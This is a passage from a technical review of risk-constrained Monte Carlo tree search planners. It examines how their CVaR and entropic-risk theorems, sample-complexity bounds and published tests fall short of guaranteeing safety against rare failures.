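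Two further theorems cover the planner's reward and the weight it puts on cost. The first limits regret, which here measures only reward, so a search that breaks the safety limit can have negative regret. With a limit of 0.01 on the robot's CVaR of cost, the best permitted policy takes each road half the time and earns 9. A search that always took the short road would break the limit but earn 10, so its regret would be −1 per simulation.

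According to the second theorem, λ approaches its best value at a rate of 1/√t after t updates. The appendix proves only the weaker result that λ's distance from that value does not grow much. The proof also uses a step size of 1/t, which can make λ approach its best value as slowly as in CC-POMCP. The robot's best λ under this limit is 100, and reaching it takes about e^10,000 simulations even with the correct CVaR.

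### A margin that fits only one of two theorems

Wasserstein-MCTS adds the margin ε₀/(τ√N) to its estimate, where N is the number of visits. If the estimate plus the margin is within the limit, Zhang and colleagues state that the true CVaR is within it too, with probability at least

$$1-\frac{2}{T^2}-2e^{-2\varepsilon_0^2}$$

where T is the number of simulations. This is above zero only if ε₀ is greater than 0.59, and it reaches 95% at about 1.36. The proof of the planner's regret theorem suggests a much smaller value, such as √(ln T/T). For 1,000 simulations that is 0.083, and the stated probability is then at least −0.97, which is true of any planner.

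Choosing ε₀ = 1.36 makes the safety theorem meaningful, but the margin is then 1.38 at τ = 0.05 and 387 visits. No action would pass, because CVaR on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1. The margin falls to 0.01 only after 7.4 million visits. The published proof of the probability contains an invalid step, although the same standard inequality gives the result for independent samples.

### Entropic risk and the factor exp(2βR)

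For a single decision, Santos and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated entropic risk shrinks at the rate

$$\frac{e^{2\beta R}}{\sqrt n}$$

apart from an unstated constant, when losses lie between −R and R. In their tests, total losses lay between 0 and 1. Subtracting one half from every loss leaves the choice of action unchanged, so R can be 0.5. If the unstated constant were 1, an error of at most 0.1 would take 100·e^(2β) simulations.

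| β | Simulations for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 739 |
| 5 | 2.2 million |
| 25 | 5 × 10^23 |

Santos and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations per decision. At β = 1, the rate is compatible with good estimates at that budget. According to the table, β = 5 requires 440 times as many simulations, yet ERM-MCTS came within 0.001 of the optimum on the small task where the optimum is known.

Part of the exponential growth is unavoidable. At β = 25, a loss of 1 that occurs once in 490 million runs has an entropic risk of 0.2, while a harmless action has a risk of 0. A planner that is accurate to within 0.1 must distinguish the two. By the two-simulator argument, any algorithm needs about 1.5 billion simulations to do so. The hardest problems at β = 25 therefore need somewhere between 1.5 billion simulations and the 5 × 10^23 in the table.

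The theorem for the whole tree has the same dependence on √n, but its constant also depends on the number of actions and on the gap between the best two. An operator doesn't know that gap before the search.

### PATSO's constant grows fortyfold per step

For a single decision, a constant can be calculated for Trinh and colleagues' planners. If returns span a range R, the average distance between the sampled and true distributions after n visits is at most R/(2√n), and CVaR can magnify that distance by 1/τ. The robot's returns span 1,000 when a crash subtracts 1,000, so at τ = 0.05 the average error is at most 10,000/√n. The short road's CVaR is −10 and the long road's is 8, so telling them apart requires an error below about 9. The bound falls to that level after about 1.2 million visits to the short road.

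In a deeper tree, errors pass upwards. Write C_{h+1} for the constant one level down. The induction step in the proof for PATSO bounds the average error of an action's CVaR by

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(2\gamma\,C_{h+1}\sum_{s'}\sqrt{p(s'\mid s,a)}+c_0R_h\Big)\,n^{-1/2}$$

where γ is the discount factor, R_h is the range of returns at that depth and c₀ is a fixed number. The factor 2 appears because the parent keeps values from early simulations, when the estimates below were still poor. The sum of square roots is at least 1, since √p is never smaller than p. The constant therefore grows by at least 2γ/τ per level, which is about 40 at τ = 0.05 and γ near 1, and about 8 at τ = 0.25.

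The vehicle task has seven steps and uses τ = 0.05, so its seven levels multiply the constant by 40^7, or about 1.6 × 10^11. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of n, the number of simulations needed grows by the square of that factor, about 3 × 10^22. The cliff task has 32 steps, and the same calculation gives a factor of about 10^102. The tests used at most 100,000 simulations.

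Here too, some of the growth comes from the objective. Nested CVaR can depend entirely on an event of probability τ^H. With H = 7 steps and τ = 0.05, that event occurs on average once in 1.3 billion runs. A search that starts every run at the root needs 3.8 billion runs for a 95% chance of sampling it.

### The price of never exceeding the budget

Researchers who study learning in constrained problems distinguish two goals, which *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) defines for a learner with a simulator. Both require a policy that earns nearly the best reward. Relaxed feasibility lets the policy violate the constraint slightly, while strict feasibility allows no violation.

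The relaxed goal costs almost nothing extra. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves that it takes about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) simulator calls, up to logarithms, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. An ordinary problem without a constraint takes the same number. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) has a matching result for a learner that must start every run from the beginning. With a horizon of H steps, its two bounds are

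$$\text{relaxed: }\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\qquad\qquad\text{strict: }\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

where ζ is the margin by which the safest policy stays within the constraint. The strict bound is larger by a factor of H²/ζ². For the robot with B = 0.0005, the long road leaves a margin of 0.0005, so the factor is 4 million. In Manhattan, with 200 steps and a budget of 0.15, it is at least 1.8 million.

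ζ appears because the learner has to aim below the real limit to allow for its errors. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) tightens the constraint by a small multiple of εζ before planning, and its bound also contains 1/(ε²ζ²). A small margin ζ leaves little room for tightening, so the estimates have to be more accurate.

If the risk budget is zero, the margin is also zero and the strict bound becomes infinite, because no number of crash-free simulations can prove that a crash is impossible.

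The relaxed result offers limited reassurance about safety because it uses the same ε for the lost reward and the excess cost. An ε of 0.1 may be acceptable for a reward between 0 and 1, but as an excess cost it is 200 times the robot's budget. Reducing ε to 0.0005 takes 40,000 times as many samples. Even then, the robot could take the short road on every trip, because that road's expected cost of 0.001 equals B + ε.

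None of these formulas can be used to set n for a tree search, because they apply to algorithms that learn a policy for every state, and Manhattan has about 10^21 states. But the choice between a relaxed and a strict guarantee also applies to tree search. Threshold UCT's theorem gives the relaxed guarantee, so an operator who wants the strict one has to run the planner with a budget of B − ε. For the robot, ε has to be below 0.0005.

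### Why a huge bound does not prove that a planner fails

The large simulation counts for individual planners are all worst-case upper bounds, so fewer simulations may be enough. By CVaR-MCTS's theorem, 590,000 visits are enough to keep the error at 0.1. For the robot's short road, 387 independent simulated trips achieve that with a probability of 99.3%, because the observed crash rate almost never exceeds the true one by half a percentage point. For an error of 0.01, the theorem gives 59 million visits, while direct calculation for this road gives about 15,000.

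Better proofs could reduce the upper bounds, but not the two-simulator bound of 2,943 simulations, which applies to every planner that learns about the crash only by sampling at the natural rate.

The 387 trips also show that an accurate estimate doesn't guarantee a safe choice. In the 68% of searches without a crash, the robot takes the dangerous road because the estimated CVaR of cost is zero, which counts as accurate because it is within 0.1 of the true value.

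### Tested programs that differ from the theorems

For ERM-MCTS, the analysed bonus has to include constants that describe how reliably estimates settle at each depth. To get the square-root rate, the probability of an error above z/√n at depth h must fall at least as fast as z to the power −ξ_h. The exponents must satisfy

$$\xi_1>8,\qquad \xi_{h+1}=4(\xi_h+1)$$

so they roughly quadruple with every step. With five steps, as in the grocery task, the last one is above 2,388. If an action at the last decision is an even gamble between losses of 0 and 1, and β is small, the multiplier K in the bonus must be at least about √(ξ/4e), or 15. With 20 steps it must be about 490,000.

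Santos and colleagues set the multiplier to 0.3 at every depth in the main tests. This was sensible, because a multiplier of 15 would give even the worst possible action about a third of the simulations at a node with two actions and 5,000 visits. But the theorem doesn't cover a multiplier of 0.3, so the planner's good results come without a guarantee.

Trinh and colleagues acknowledge similar differences between their proofs and the program, namely the widening grid in CATSO and the merged particles in PATSO. CATSO's proof also treats every stored sample as if the planner had recalculated it with the latest estimate from lower in the tree. The program instead keeps the value from the time of the simulation, as PATSO's proof correctly assumes.

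The grid may cause less error than the theorem allows. Trinh and colleagues' theorem includes an error term proportional to the grid spacing divided by τ. With 100 intervals between −990 and 10, the spacing is 10, and dividing by τ = 0.05 gives 200. But rounding each outcome to the nearest grid point shifts it by at most 5, so at a single node the average of the worst outcomes also shifts by at most 5.

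Zhang and colleagues write that their algorithm needs to know ε₀ but that they didn't use it in their experiments, so the results can't confirm the theorem that depends on it. Threshold UCT is the exception, since its theorem holds for any fixed strength of exploration, including the value of 5 used in the tests. However, the theorem doesn't give n, the number of simulations needed for the guarantee to hold.

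### What the published tests can rule out

Because no usable theorem covers practical budgets, the evidence for safety there comes from experiments, most of which have too few runs to detect rare failures. A planner with no failures in 200 independent runs could still have a failure rate as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. With 30 runs, as in each of Zhang and colleagues' driving tests, that upper limit is 9.5%, and the worst 10% of outcomes consists of three runs.

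PATSO had no falls in 10,000 runs of Trinh and colleagues' cliff task, which suggests a fall rate of at most 0.03%. But those runs came from only 50 searches, each followed by 200 runs that tested the recommended action. If PATSO recommended the dangerous route in 5.8% of searches, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 50 searches did so. UCT usually took that route and fell in 4% of its runs, so a planner that chose it in 5.8% of searches would fall at least 0.2% of the time, about eight times the 0.03% limit.

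The grocery task has a similar problem. The adapted Hayes method crushed no items in 500 episodes at β = 25, and Santos and colleagues report an interval from 0 to 0. They calculated it by bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the observed results, so the new samples contained no failures either. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6%, or a crushed item in three of 500 episodes.

Kurečka and colleagues' weak test has a tolerance of 0.05, so a planner with a budget of zero can destroy up to nine robots in 300 runs of Avoid and still pass. At higher budgets, a planner can keep to its budget and still fail by chance. With B = 0.35, a planner whose true expected cost is exactly 0.35 passes only 57% of the time, so some of the planners that failed on the small maps may have kept to the budget. If the tolerance were reduced from 0.05 to 0.001 at B = 0.15, a planner that uses its budget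 exactly would need about 350,000 runs per configuration to have even a 50% chance of passing.

The hazards in the tests were also too frequent to test how the planners handle rare events at these budgets. The cliff task's wind hazard, for example, has a 2% probability, which is not rare for a planner with 10,000 simulations. The delivery robot's crash appears in at most 32% of its searches. For a hazard to be that hard to sample with 10,000 simulations, it would have to occur about once in 26,000 uses. At that rate, an evaluation would need about 77,000 runs to have a 95% chance of observing at least one failure.

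Measuring the risk takes less computation in an artificial task, because the researcher knows the hazard probability. The researcher can run the search many times and count how often it chooses the dangerous action. A thousand searches give that share to within about three percentage points, and multiplying it by the known probability gives the real risk, however rare the catastrophe is.
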